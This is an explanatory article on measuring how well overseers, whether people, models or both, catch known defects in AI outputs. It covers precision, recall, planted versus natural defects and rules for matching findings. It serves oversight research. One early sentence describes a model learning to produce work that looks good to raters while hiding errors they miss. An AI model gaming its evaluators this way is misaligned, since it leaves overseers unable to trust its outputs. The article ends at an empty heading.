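# Matching AI-assisted critiques to reference defect lists with precision and recall

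## Scoring an overseer against a list of known defects

When an AI system produces a long piece of work, such as a program, a summary or a statistical analysis, somebody has to check it. One way to measure how well they check is to give them an output whose defects the experimenter already knows, ask them to write down every flaw they see, and count how many of the known defects they found. The *overseer* is whoever does the checking, which can be a person, a model, or a person helped by a model. An *oversight protocol* is a fixed way of organising the checking, such as having a person work alone or having a person edit a model's draft critique.

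The method belongs to research on scalable oversight, for which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making good use of limited human oversight when training AI models, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Both are difficult because people cannot spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay. OpenAI argued in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that a model trained on people's judgements may then produce work that looks good to them but contains errors they systematically miss.

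Researchers have proposed several protocols in response. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, trained evaluators take over part of the judging. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank such methods for agents in production on current evidence. Ranking them requires a score, and the obvious one is a poor choice.

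### What a verdict leaves out

An overseer can call a flawed output bad for a reason unrelated to the flaw. The obvious way to score the overseer, checking whether its "good" or "bad" verdict is right, would still count that verdict as correct. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) measured how often this happens. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of small hardware designs, one correct and one buggy in each pair, and saw one design at a time. Mahmud then used model judges to audit the explanation behind each of the 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, and a human checked every explanation the judges flagged as spurious.

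Overall, 94% of the explanations named the real defect, and the strongest reviewers were almost always right for the right reason. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model, called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them. It also rejected 41% of the correct designs, so a good part of its apparent skill was just a tendency to reject designs. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 flagged a design with a faulty reset, but both blamed legal syntax and never mentioned the reset.

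Those designs were at most 134 lines long. The verdict is probably even less informative for a longer output. Almost any long analysis has some flaw, so "bad" is nearly always correct, whichever flaw the overseer saw.

The remedy is to score the overseer's stated reason. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, did this for judge models using answers that cited an internet standard after a newer document had replaced it. A judge got credit only if it named the cited document and said that it had been replaced. A judge that complained of a content error had noticed a problem without identifying it, but would have gotten credit if any complaint counted as a catch.

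### The counts

A *critique* is the full text an overseer writes about the flaws of one output, and a *finding* is each flaw the overseer claims in it. The *reference list* contains the defects known before anyone scores the critique. Some lists consist of *planted defects*, which someone put into the output on purpose. A *match* is a decision that a finding reports the same flaw as an entry on the list, and the *matcher* is the person, rule or model that makes this decision.

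A true positive is a finding that matches an entry. A false positive is a finding that matches none. A false negative is an entry that no finding matches. Two ratios follow:

- precision = findings that match the list ÷ all findings
- recall = listed defects that some finding matches ÷ all listed defects

Precision is calculated over findings, and recall over defects. This difference is easy to overlook because the two numerators are equal when matching findings and defects correspond one to one. If an overseer reports the same defect twice, however, both findings count toward precision, but the defect counts only once toward recall. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses one set for the items an AI reviewer writes about a paper and another for the reference items from human reviews.

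Precision and recall come from information retrieval. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) defines precision as the share of retrieved documents that are relevant and recall as the share of relevant documents that are retrieved. Neither ratio uses the number of irrelevant documents that the search correctly left out. This suits the checking of AI outputs, because nobody can count the flaws that an output does not have, and ordinary accuracy can't be computed without that count of true negatives.

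Neither precision nor recall is enough by itself. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers; the best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Litvak did not measure false positives, so the best system could have made a few false complaints or hundreds. In *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), where AI agents look for injected defects in apps, two agents built on DeepSeek models found the same number of defects and so had equal recall, but 10.0% of one agent's reports matched the list, compared with 7.9% of the other's.

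To get a single number, evaluators usually take the harmonic mean of precision and recall, known as F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. An overseer with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55. Christen and colleagues trace the measure to a 1979 book by the information scientist van Rijsbergen, whose general formula can weight recall more or less heavily than precision. The name came later, apparently by accident, when organisers of a 1992 conference mistook a different function F in the book for the measure. Christen and colleagues find little theoretical justification for the harmonic mean. Its main attraction is the convenience of combining two numbers into one.

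A finding can be true without matching the list, since the list may be incomplete, so an unmatched finding is not necessarily a false positive. *List precision* is the share of findings that match the list, which is how *GUITAR-Bench* defines precision. *Adjudicated precision* is the share judged true after someone has checked each unmatched finding. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of errors in published AI papers, estimated adjudicated precision through human review of the issues an AI checker had flagged, and estimated recall by injecting errors into other papers.

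### The 2022 summarisation experiment

OpenAI ran an early experiment with all of these elements. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3-style language models to write critiques of summaries. Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a text, such as a character in a story. The texts were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words.

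Each question had three answers. The model wrote one, and a paid labeler wrote the other two, one honest and one meant to mislead. Six other labelers then reviewed the answers, two per answer, one with help and one without. All of them had instructions to write as many different critiques as they could think of, with no time limit. The labelers with help also saw critiques from the model, eight before duplicates were removed, ordered by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness. They could adopt any of these with a click and then edit the wording, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

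Labelers with AI assistance reported about 50% more flaws. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because a labeler who sees eight plausible complaints may accept a few that are wrong. Saunders and colleagues conceded that they could not tell a valid critique of a poor answer from a misleading critique of a good one.

The misleading summaries offered a way around this problem. Their writers tried to make them clearly wrong, but in ways a reader would need a long time to notice, such as contradicting a detail buried in the text or leaving out something important. Each writer also recorded the intended flaw, usually just one per summary, and this record served as the reference list. After the other labelers submitted their critiques, the same writer decided whether any of them covered the intended flaw and separately judged whether each critique was valid.

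| What the writers counted | With model critiques | Without | Corresponding measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended flaws found | 45% ± 5 | 27% ± 5 | Recall |
| Critiques judged valid | 71% | 73% | Adjudicated precision |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.96 ± 0.09 | 0.62 ± 0.07 | Number of true findings |
| Valid new critiques per answer | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.18 ± 0.05 | Unlisted valid flaws |

The best-supported result is the 18-point gap in recall between the two groups. The margins are one standard error, so the gap is about two and a half times its own standard error if the groups were independent. Precision hardly changed, which counters the concern that labelers were accepting whatever the model offered.

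Even at constant precision, more critiques mean more invalid ones. Dividing the number of valid critiques by the share judged valid gives a total of about 1.35 critiques per answer with help and 0.85 without. Roughly 0.4 critiques per answer were therefore invalid with help, against 0.2 without, so anyone acting on the assisted critiques had more wrong ones to discard.

The last row covers *unlisted valid flaws*, real defects that an overseer reports but the reference list lacks. The difference of 0.06 between the groups is thin evidence for the further gain from assistance that Saunders and colleagues report, because it is smaller than its standard error of about 0.08. Overseers in both groups did find such flaws, even though the writers knew their own summaries well.

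The samples released with the paper also show that two labelers can give the same rating when only one of them has found the planted flaw. One misleading summary claimed that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by judges, which the source text does not support. Two labelers each rated this summary 5 out of 7. The one with help named the false claim about judges, while the one without help complained only about missing responsibilities.

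In another sample, the text says that soldiers came for a girl's father, but the misleading summary says they came for her mother. The labeler with help reported this as a critical error but still gave the summary 7 out of 7, the mark for a perfect answer. The rating was presumably a slip, but a score based on ratings would have counted the error as completely missed.

In the Alignment Forum post *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former member of the OpenAI team thought the deliberately misleading summaries were the cleanest evaluation in the paper. The writer argued that natural errors in model-written summaries probably behave in much the same way but are much harder to measure. The writer considered the work as a whole promising early evidence, but not yet a convincing demonstration.

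The rise from 27% to 45% is not a good estimate of what a current model adds to human review. The models were far weaker than current ones. The task was also easy; OpenAI noted that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries. And the labelers came from the same pool whose critiques had trained the model.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met a fixed set of requirements, with and without an AI assistant. The assistant generally raised their precision, and there was no evidence that it lowered recall. In the 2022 study, recall rose and precision stayed the same. The tasks differ considerably, since a reviewer with a fixed set of requirements does not have to think of what might be wrong. Still, the different results are a reason to report both precision and recall whenever one protocol replaces another.

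### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has analyzed a medical trial and produced a script, a table of results and a few pages of text. The reference list contains five defects in this analysis, R1 to R5. Overseers examine the analysis under two protocols, A and B. The critique under A contains four findings, and the critique under B contains ten.

| Listed defect | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| R1: the script silently drops rows with missing outcomes | match | match |
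| R2: a join, the step that merges two tables, duplicates patients | match | match (doubtful) |
| R3: the text reports a one-sided p-value as two-sided | match | – |
| R4: the script uses an unsafe file path, which could expose or overwrite other files | – | match |
| R5: a percentage in the text contradicts the table | – | match |

The case is invented, but most of its defects have real counterparts. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) lists wrong join types, which lose valid rows or create spurious ones, among the errors AI agents make when writing database code. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes AI reviewers catching silently dropped observations, as well as values in the text that differ from those in the code.

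*Grading the Grader* (2026) describes a case similar to R3. An AI system reported a p-value of 0.006 from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. A two-sided test, the convention for that question, would have doubled the p-value. The code ran without error, and the accompanying text confidently described the evidence as strong.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, planted eight defects in a plan and a notebook for a data analysis and had 20 professionals review both without AI help. Together, the participants caught 54 defects out of a possible 160, a recall of 34%. Fourteen noticed that the analysis had filtered out the rows it needed for comparison. Nobody noticed that the code did not do what the surrounding text claimed, or that the write-up never stated its near-zero result.

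In the invented trial, three of A's four findings match known defects, and they cover three of the five defects on the list. Four of B's ten findings match, and they cover four of the five.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol A | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Protocol B | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.53 |

Protocol A scores higher on precision and F1, while B scores higher on recall. The formulas give every listed defect the same weight, so B's recall doesn't reflect that it missed the mislabelled p-value, which bears directly on what the trial showed, and gained credit for a file path that does not affect the result.

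B's scores are also provisional. Its match to R2 is doubtful because, although the finding points to the right step of the analysis, a strict matcher could decide that it describes a different problem. B's six unmatched findings count as false positives because the list has no entry for them, but nobody has checked them yet, and some may be real flaws in the analysis.

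## How reference lists are made and what they leave out

Evaluators get reference lists in three main ways. They can plant defects in an output, or have a model plant them. They can collect flaws that earlier reviewers wrote down. Or they can treat whatever somebody later corrected in the work as a defect.

| Source of the list | What the evaluator knows | What the list lacks | Recall it supports | Precision it supports |
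|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting | The place and cause of each defect | Defects the output already had | Share of planted defects found | A minimum, unless the rest of the output is sound |
| Earlier reviewers | Somebody noticed the flaw and described it | Everything those reviewers missed | Share found of the flaws people notice | A minimum |
| Later fixes | Somebody thought the flaw worth repairing | Flaws nobody has repaired | Share of repaired defects found | A minimum, often a very low one |

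Measured precision is only a minimum, because findings that match nothing on the reference list may still be true. Pairing a flawed output with a correct version helps identify false alarms. In Mahmud's hardware pairs, any rejection of the correct design counted as one. But the version labeled correct can itself be wrong. All 12 models misjudged one design because the version labeled correct did not match the specification.

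The source of the list can also determine which protocol looks better, even when the critiques stay the same. In the invented trial, suppose a statistician planted R1 and R2, an earlier reviewer had recorded R3, and a later correction revealed R4 and R5. If B's doubtful match to R2 counts, protocols A and B both have a recall of 100% on the planted defects alone. If R3 is added, A finds 3 of 3 and B finds 2 of 3. If R4 and R5 are added instead, B finds 4 of 4 and A finds 2 of 4.

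### Planting defects by hand

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model based on GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. They needed code with known bugs, both to train the model and to test it. Their contractors came from the pool of people whose ratings trained ChatGPT, and they produced the bugs by "tampering" with ChatGPT's answers to programming questions:

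1. The contractor edits the code to insert a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it in code review. This description becomes the entry on the reference list.
3. The contractor has a critic model review the altered code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
4. The contractor compares several critiques of the code and rates, from 1 to 7, whether each one points out the inserted bug.

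The check in step 3 is loose. If the critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the bug passes with probability 1 − *p*³. A bug caught half the time passes in 87.5% of cases, and one caught 90% of the time still passes in 27%. Although OpenAI did not strictly enforce the check, it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the research team and the models.

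The rule also puts particular models at a disadvantage. Contractors checked many of the bugs against ChatGPT and many against an early CriticGPT, which should lower those models' recall somewhat. Both models still caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though nothing in the procedure selected bugs that people miss. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each answer. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers' shorter critiques, then to their limited knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

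Planted code might also contain a giveaway, such as an odd style, that lets a critic find the edit without understanding the bug. To test for this, the OpenAI team trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, so a simple giveaway is unlikely.

A known bug helped mainly by giving raters something definite to judge. They agreed more often on whether a critique included the reference bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better on ordinary low-rated answers without a reference bug, but agreed more often when the code had an inserted bug and they could see its description. The inserted bugs were probably also more severe, so having a reference bug may not explain all of that difference. Still, the high agreement on bug inclusion is good evidence that raters answer a specific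 question more consistently.

Code with a reference bug may also contain other bugs. Contractors occasionally rated a model's critique as more comprehensive than their own description of the bug they had planted, perhaps because the model had found other serious problems.

### Planting defects with a model

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, to insert errors into papers. They started with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Peer review made it less likely that a paper already had a serious error, and recent papers were less likely to be in the models' training data.

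Each model listed a paper's main falsifiable claims. For each claim, it rewrote one or more passages to add a conceptual error that undermined the claim, then explained the error. Fresh copies of the same model did most of the filtering.

| Errors remaining after each step | Made by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Made by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Removing edits that announce the error or only restate a known limitation | 4,008 | 9,105 |
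| Removing errors the model considers too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Removing edits that do not fit the paper's source text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Removing errors the model finds when it searches the altered paper | 1,560 (39%) | 632 (7%) |
| Compiling the paper as a PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| Choosing one error at random per paper | 448 | 265 |

The last row gives the 713 paper-error pairs in the benchmark. The gap between 39% and 7% comes mostly from how the models rated difficulty. After reading the explanations, GPT-5 rejected 81% of its valid errors as too easy, and Gemini rejected 16%. When the models had to search for the remaining errors, GPT-5 found 53% of its own and Gemini found a similar 47% of its own.

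One of Gemini's edits is to a paper about reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's submissions. In the original, a reviewer's bid on a paper doubles the score that decides the assignment. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1. At the average text similarity in one of the datasets, a bid raises the score from 0.26 to 0.52 under the original formula, but only to 0.36 under the edited one. The paper's claim that colluders can secure up to 30% of their target papers no longer follows from the method it describes.

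The edit weakens the formula but keeps the results obtained with the original. If the researchers had used the weaker formula, their experiments would probably have shown less successful collusion, and the paper would have been consistent. A planted error can therefore contradict the rest of a text in a way that a real mistake in an experiment would not.

People who checked 59 errors from each model judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's to be valid. The invalid ones mostly restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper. At those rates, about 55 of the 713 entries would not be errors, and an overseer who rightly ignored them would lose up to 8 points of recall. The number of invalid entries may be lower, because two annotators who checked a subset of 58 agreed that only one was invalid.

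### Why recall on filtered errors is relative

GPT-5, the best of five models, found 39% of the FLAWS errors when it could submit up to ten passages per paper. This isn't an estimate of the share it would find in an ordinary flawed paper, because the filters had removed the errors that were easy for GPT-5 or Gemini.

Filtering a reference list can greatly change an overseer's recall. For example, the model DeepSeek Reasoner found 28% of the errors made by GPT-5 that remained after filters had removed 93% of the original set. If it would have caught 90% of the removed errors, its recall on the whole set would have been about 86%. The 90% is invented, but the same overseer could plausibly have either score, depending on how strict the filter is. Recall on a filtered list is still useful for comparing overseers on that list.

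A model's score on errors it planted itself is even harder to interpret. The score may be unusually low because the filter removed the errors the model had found. It may also be unusually high, because the model tends to plant the same kinds of mistake it searches for, or because it recognises something in its own wording. Xi and colleagues left these scores out of their ranking.

Their data show no clear effect in either direction. GPT-5 found 44% of Gemini's errors and 31% of its own, a relative drop of 30%. Three models that planted no errors also did worse on GPT-5's errors than on Gemini's, with drops of between 26% and 38%, so GPT-5's errors seem to have been harder for all the models to find. Gemini found 23% of its own errors and 14% of GPT-5's, a drop only slightly larger than the others'. The two effects may be small, or they may cancel out. A model that misses an error once may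 also find it later, particularly as the final test used a more lenient rule for what counted as found.

### Flaws that earlier reviewers recorded

OpenAI also tested CriticGPT on Human Detected Bugs, which were naturally occurring flaws in ChatGPT's output that a rater had already described and marked down. McAleese and colleagues found these bugs less severe on average than the Human Inserted Bugs and easier for people to catch.

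If a reference list contains only flaws that a person has already caught, recall on that list measures how well an overseer finds the sort of flaw that people notice. The list leaves out flaws that people systematically miss.

Another of OpenAI's experiments suggests how common unrecorded flaws are. The team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Still, many answers with no recorded flaw did have one.

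Retraction notes and online comments provide similar lists for published research. Xi and colleagues point out that the notes often don't identify the exact error, and that a withdrawn paper may contain other errors. For code, *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SWR-Bench, which has 1,000 manually verified pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Manual verification can remove bad entries, but it adds missing ones only if the verifiers look for new flaws. Khan and colleagues recommend scoring each item against several references.

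### Defects inferred from later fixes

A repair is evidence that someone thought the original was wrong, even if every reviewer had approved it. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used such repairs to build a reference list from SWE-Bench, which pairs reported software problems with the patches that solved them.

They first asked a model, Claude Opus 4.5, whether more careful review of an earlier change might have prevented the problem, and dropped the cases where it answered no. For the rest, they used `git blame` to find which earlier changes had last touched the lines that the patch modified, and kept a case only if those lines traced back to a single pull request. This left 584 of the 2,294 cases. Overseers then review the pull request, and the reference entry is Claude's description of the defect.

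The patch is solid evidence that a defect existed, but which change introduced it is less certain, because the last change to a line may have been cosmetic and the defect may be older. The filters drop defects that arise from the interaction of several changes, and defects that Claude wrongly judged impossible to catch in review. The list also omits defects that have not been fixed yet, because it is inferred from fixes.

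Each pull request in the benchmark has one listed defect, although it may contain others. An overseer who reports five real defects, one of them listed, gets a list precision of 20%. Pereira and colleagues instead report how often overseers find the listed defect and what share of all comments are useful. On a subset of 174 cases, the best systems found about a third of the listed defects.

### How many planted errors people find

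Medical journals ran experiments of this kind with human reviewers long before language models existed. Godlee et al., in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), altered an accepted paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. According to *The Peer Review Process*, they had added eight errors, and no reviewer spotted more than five. The 221 reviewers who sent in reports noted two on average, a recall of 25%. Neither hiding the authors' identities nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the detection rate.

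*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each reviewer was due to assess three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors inserted. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Some reviewers received training after the first paper, but it had only a slight effect.

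The reviewers caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigned patients to treatments, more often than any other error. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

Individual reviewers differed a great deal. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. With that spread and ten reviewers per protocol, the difference between two protocols' average scores would have a standard error of about 0.85 errors, roughly a third of the average score.

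These figures probably understate how many flaws people can find when they try to list them all, since a journal reviewer's job is to advise on publication. But reviewers can also miss flaws central to that advice. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that a fictitious manuscript's results failed to support its conclusions.

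*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of natural defects, in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. That is not far below the 25% to 33% for planted errors, but it is weak evidence that the two are equally hard to find, because reporting deficiencies are missing information, while many of the planted errors were faults of method.

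### Whether planted defects predict natural ones

The former OpenAI team member who discussed the 2022 summaries guessed that natural defects behave much like planted ones. Anyone who uses planted defects to measure oversight, or to estimate how many natural defects remain undiscovered, makes a similar assumption.

The entries on a reference list must first be real defects. Checks on FLAWS suggest that most planted ones are, but a few bad entries can lower measured recall a lot because no competent overseer will "find" them. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly buggy designs worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of all the bugs that the 12 models had apparently missed. Most of the benchmark's bugs were natural failures of code-writing models, so lists of natural defects need auditing too.

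The planted defects also need to have a similar mix of types to natural ones, and this assumption looks the weakest. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors planted in astrophysics papers but only 22% of the citation errors. Its overall recall of 60% depends on the experimenters' choice to plant nearly equal numbers of each type. Detection rates also generally rose with the severity of the error. Evaluators could reweight the results if they knew how often each type and severity occurs naturally, but nobody has that information for most kinds of AI output.

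Even defects of a similar type may differ in how hard they are to find. Mahmud compared natural and planted bugs in the same 42 designs. The 12 models together missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Recall barely differs, at 94% and 98%, but the models missed natural bugs about three times as often. According to Mahmud, the planted bugs were easier to find because each changed a single visible symbol, such as a comparison sign, while the natural bugs sat inside code that a model had generated to look right.

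*Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that every review system it tested did worse on real mistakes in papers than on planted contradictions, some of which disrupted the flow of the text. Litvak's first planted errors were so easy to spot that AI models quickly found them, and making good ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes.

OpenAI found the opposite in its comparison set, where inserted bugs were harder for people to find than natural ones. The method of planting probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI's contractors were trying to get bugs past a critic, and the natural bugs in the comparison had already been caught once. Because the results point in opposite directions, they don't support a general correction for estimating recall on natural defects from recall on planted ones.

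Planted defects may rank overseers in the same order as natural defects, even if the absolute scores differ. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, scored five models on 100 small code changes with planted bugs and on 50 real pull requests that had fixed bugs.

| Model | F1 on planted bugs | F1 on real pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 0.066 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.804 | 0.007 |
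| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.050 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.774 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.753 | 0.038 |

Haiku led on both sets, but Minimax fell from second place to last and GPT-5.4 mini rose from last to third. The rank correlation between the two sets is only 0.3, but with only five models, a value that low could easily be due to chance.

The large drop in F1 is weak evidence about planting itself, because the median planted change was 5 lines long and the median real one was 117. The list of real bugs was also poor, because a program marked every passage that a fix had removed or changed as the location of a bug, even though fixes also contain reformatting and unrelated tidying. The pull requests under review were the fixes themselves, so a competent reviewer may have found little wrong with them. The scoring is also odd, because adding another model's findings to Haiku's lowered recall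 in all four pairings, which should not happen when the combined critique keeps everything Haiku reported.

OpenAI's two bug sets give clearer evidence that the ranking of critics can change with the set of bugs. A version of CriticGPT trained without the later search step missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT, but its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's on the Human Detected Bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that this version had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It was also more cautious and had less training overall, and the two tests used different measures, so the kind of bug may not fully explain the change in ranking.

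Other comparisons in the same study held on both sets. Adding the search step generally improved results, and every model beat a less-trained version of ChatGPT. The ranking of overseers seems least reliable when one of them has trained on the kind of planted defect used in the test. In that case, it is worth collecting even a small set of natural defects before relying on the ranking.

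## When a reported flaw is the same as a listed one

In the invented trial, the rule the matcher applies determines whether protocol B's finding on R2, the join that duplicates patients, counts as a match. Suppose the script merges a table of 200 patients with a table of their clinic visits. Every patient has at least one visit and some have several, so the merged table has 260 rows, and later steps treat each row as a separate patient.

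B's overseer flagged the right line of the script but wrote that the merge loses patients who have no recorded visit. The overseer recommended a left join, a merge that keeps every patient. Since every patient has a visit, the merge loses nobody, and a left join would still produce 260 rows.

### The parts of a defect report

A complete defect report gives the defect's place, cause, consequence and remedy. For R2, the place is the merge line. The cause is that the visits table has several rows for some patients, and the consequence is that the results describe 260 patients instead of 200. One remedy is to reduce the table to one row per patient before merging.

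The benchmark by Pereira and colleagues contains a real example from Django, a framework for building websites. Deleting a database index could crash the program (consequence), because the code searched for any index on the same columns and could also find one that enforces uniqueness (cause). The search is in a single named function (place), and the patch restricts it to indexes that don't enforce uniqueness (remedy). The model that wrote these entries was instructed to focus on the root cause, not symptoms.

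Findings often get some parts right and others wrong. In a sample from McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT reviewed code that was meant to open files only inside one directory but had a defect much like R4. Its critique quoted the faulty line, which checks only how the file's path begins. It noted that users could get around the check with a similarly named directory or with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. It recommended a function that compares whole directory names, or some more robust method. The critique has the right place and cause, but the function it recommended would not stop the symbolic link, because it does not follow links.

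A *match criterion* is a rule about which of these parts must agree before a finding counts as a match.

### Four possible rules

The simplest rule requires only that the reported flaw and the listed one be in the same place. A matcher can apply it without understanding the defect. It also rewards working out where to look, which is often the slowest part of checking a long output.

A single defect can involve several places in the code. For its 2010 Static Analysis Tool Exposition, NIST, the US standards institute, collected known vulnerabilities in open-source programs and tried to locate each one in the code. One was in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Wireshark's list of seven encryption protocol names lacked the name of a newer protocol. When traffic used that protocol, the program looked up an eighth name and read past the end of the list.

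NIST recorded the incomplete list as the "fix" location, the lookup as the "sink", and a statement between them as part of the "path". The three are far apart in the code, and a good finding could point to any of them. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs like this one, which involve many lines and are hard to localise.

The evidence for a flaw may also be outside the work under review. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) sorted 350 pull requests by where a reviewer would find the evidence for a flaw. The changed lines were enough in 232 of them, while 75 required unchanged code in the same file and 43 involved other files that depended on the changed ones. A same-place rule that accepts only changed lines could therefore reject good findings in about a third of these pull requests.

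The opposite problem arises when several defects share a location. In a later NIST exercise, described in *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023), four bugs planted in the database program SQLite all took effect at the same point in one function. Some tools correctly reported a bug there without tracing how the program reached it, so the analysts couldn't tell which of the four bugs the tools had found. They recommend giving each bug its own copy of the function in future tests.

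Under a same-cause rule, an overseer gets no credit for pointing to the right place by luck. An overseer who knows why the rows multiply can work out which results are wrong and whether a proposed repair would help. Shah and colleagues used such a rule when they required judge models to say that a cited standard had been replaced. But an overseer who gives the correct repair without explaining it also gets no credit. People can also describe a cause at different levels. One reviewer might blame R2 on repeated visits, and another on the missing check of the row count after the merge. Both understand the defect, but a literal matcher could reject either.

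If a match requires two reports to call for the same change to the work, differences in wording hardly matter. For code, a matcher can make the edit and see whether the defect disappears. But most defects have more than one good repair. An analyst could fix R2 by reducing the visits table first, removing duplicate rows afterwards, or leaving out the visits table if the analysis does not need it. An overseer could also suggest the right edit for an irrelevant reason, such as making the script run faster.

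Under the last rule, a finding matches a listed defect if a reader acting on the finding would repair that defect. This rule is closest to the purpose of checking the output, and it allows for different wordings and repairs. But the result depends on the reader. A careful statistician might repair R2 after reading almost any complaint about the merge, and the overseer would then get credit for the statistician's work. Applied literally, the rule would also match "redo the whole analysis" to every entry on the list.

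### Six hard cases

The table applies the four rules to six possible findings about R2. The first is B's.

| Finding | Same place | Same cause | Same change | Reader would repair R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The merge loses patients without visits; use a left join" | yes | no | no | only by noticing something else |
| "The results cover 260 patients, but the trial enrolled 200" | no | no | no | probably |
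| "The merge with the side-effects table duplicates patients" | no | same kind of mistake | no | only by checking other merges |
| "The join looks risky" | yes | no | no | depends on the reader |
| "Reduce visits to one row per patient before merging" | yes | not stated | yes | yes |
| "The merge may duplicate patients with several visits" | yes | yes, as a guess | not stated | yes, after a quick check |

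Protocol B's finding matches under the same-place rule but not under the same-cause rule. Without the match, B's precision falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and its recall falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the same as A's, assuming A's finding on R2 names the duplicated patients. B's only advantage over A, its higher recall, therefore depends on whether this one finding counts as a match.

Whether the finding about the side-effects table matches R2 depends on what R2 covers. If R2 covers only one merge, the finding is about a different defect and, if true, is an unlisted valid flaw. But R2 may be one example of a mistake that occurs throughout the script. NIST's security experts recorded flaws this way when they reviewed programs by hand, giving one or a few instances of each root cause. In that case, rejecting every other instance would be too strict. Whoever writes the list should state whether each entry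 covers a single instance or every instance of the mistake.

A finding matches a listed defect if it singles out that defect from the other things that could be wrong at the same place. "The join looks risky" is true and identifies the right place, but it fails this test because it would be equally true if the join dropped patients or attached visits to the wrong people. NIST had a useful rule for a similar problem, when analysts had to decide whether warnings from two tools concerned the same weakness. If one warning gave only the sink and the other gave a full path to it, the analysts called them "strongly related" when only one variable could be meant and "weakly related" when there were several candidates.

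The hedged finding identifies the flaw, and a reader can check it by counting rows. There is little reason to penalise an overseer for admitting uncertainty when the guess is this specific. A finding that the merge may duplicate patients, lose them or mix them up would be different, because an overseer could write that about any merge without looking at the data. A matcher could treat each of those possibilities as a separate finding, so that the wrong guesses lower precision.

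### How NIST sorted tool warnings

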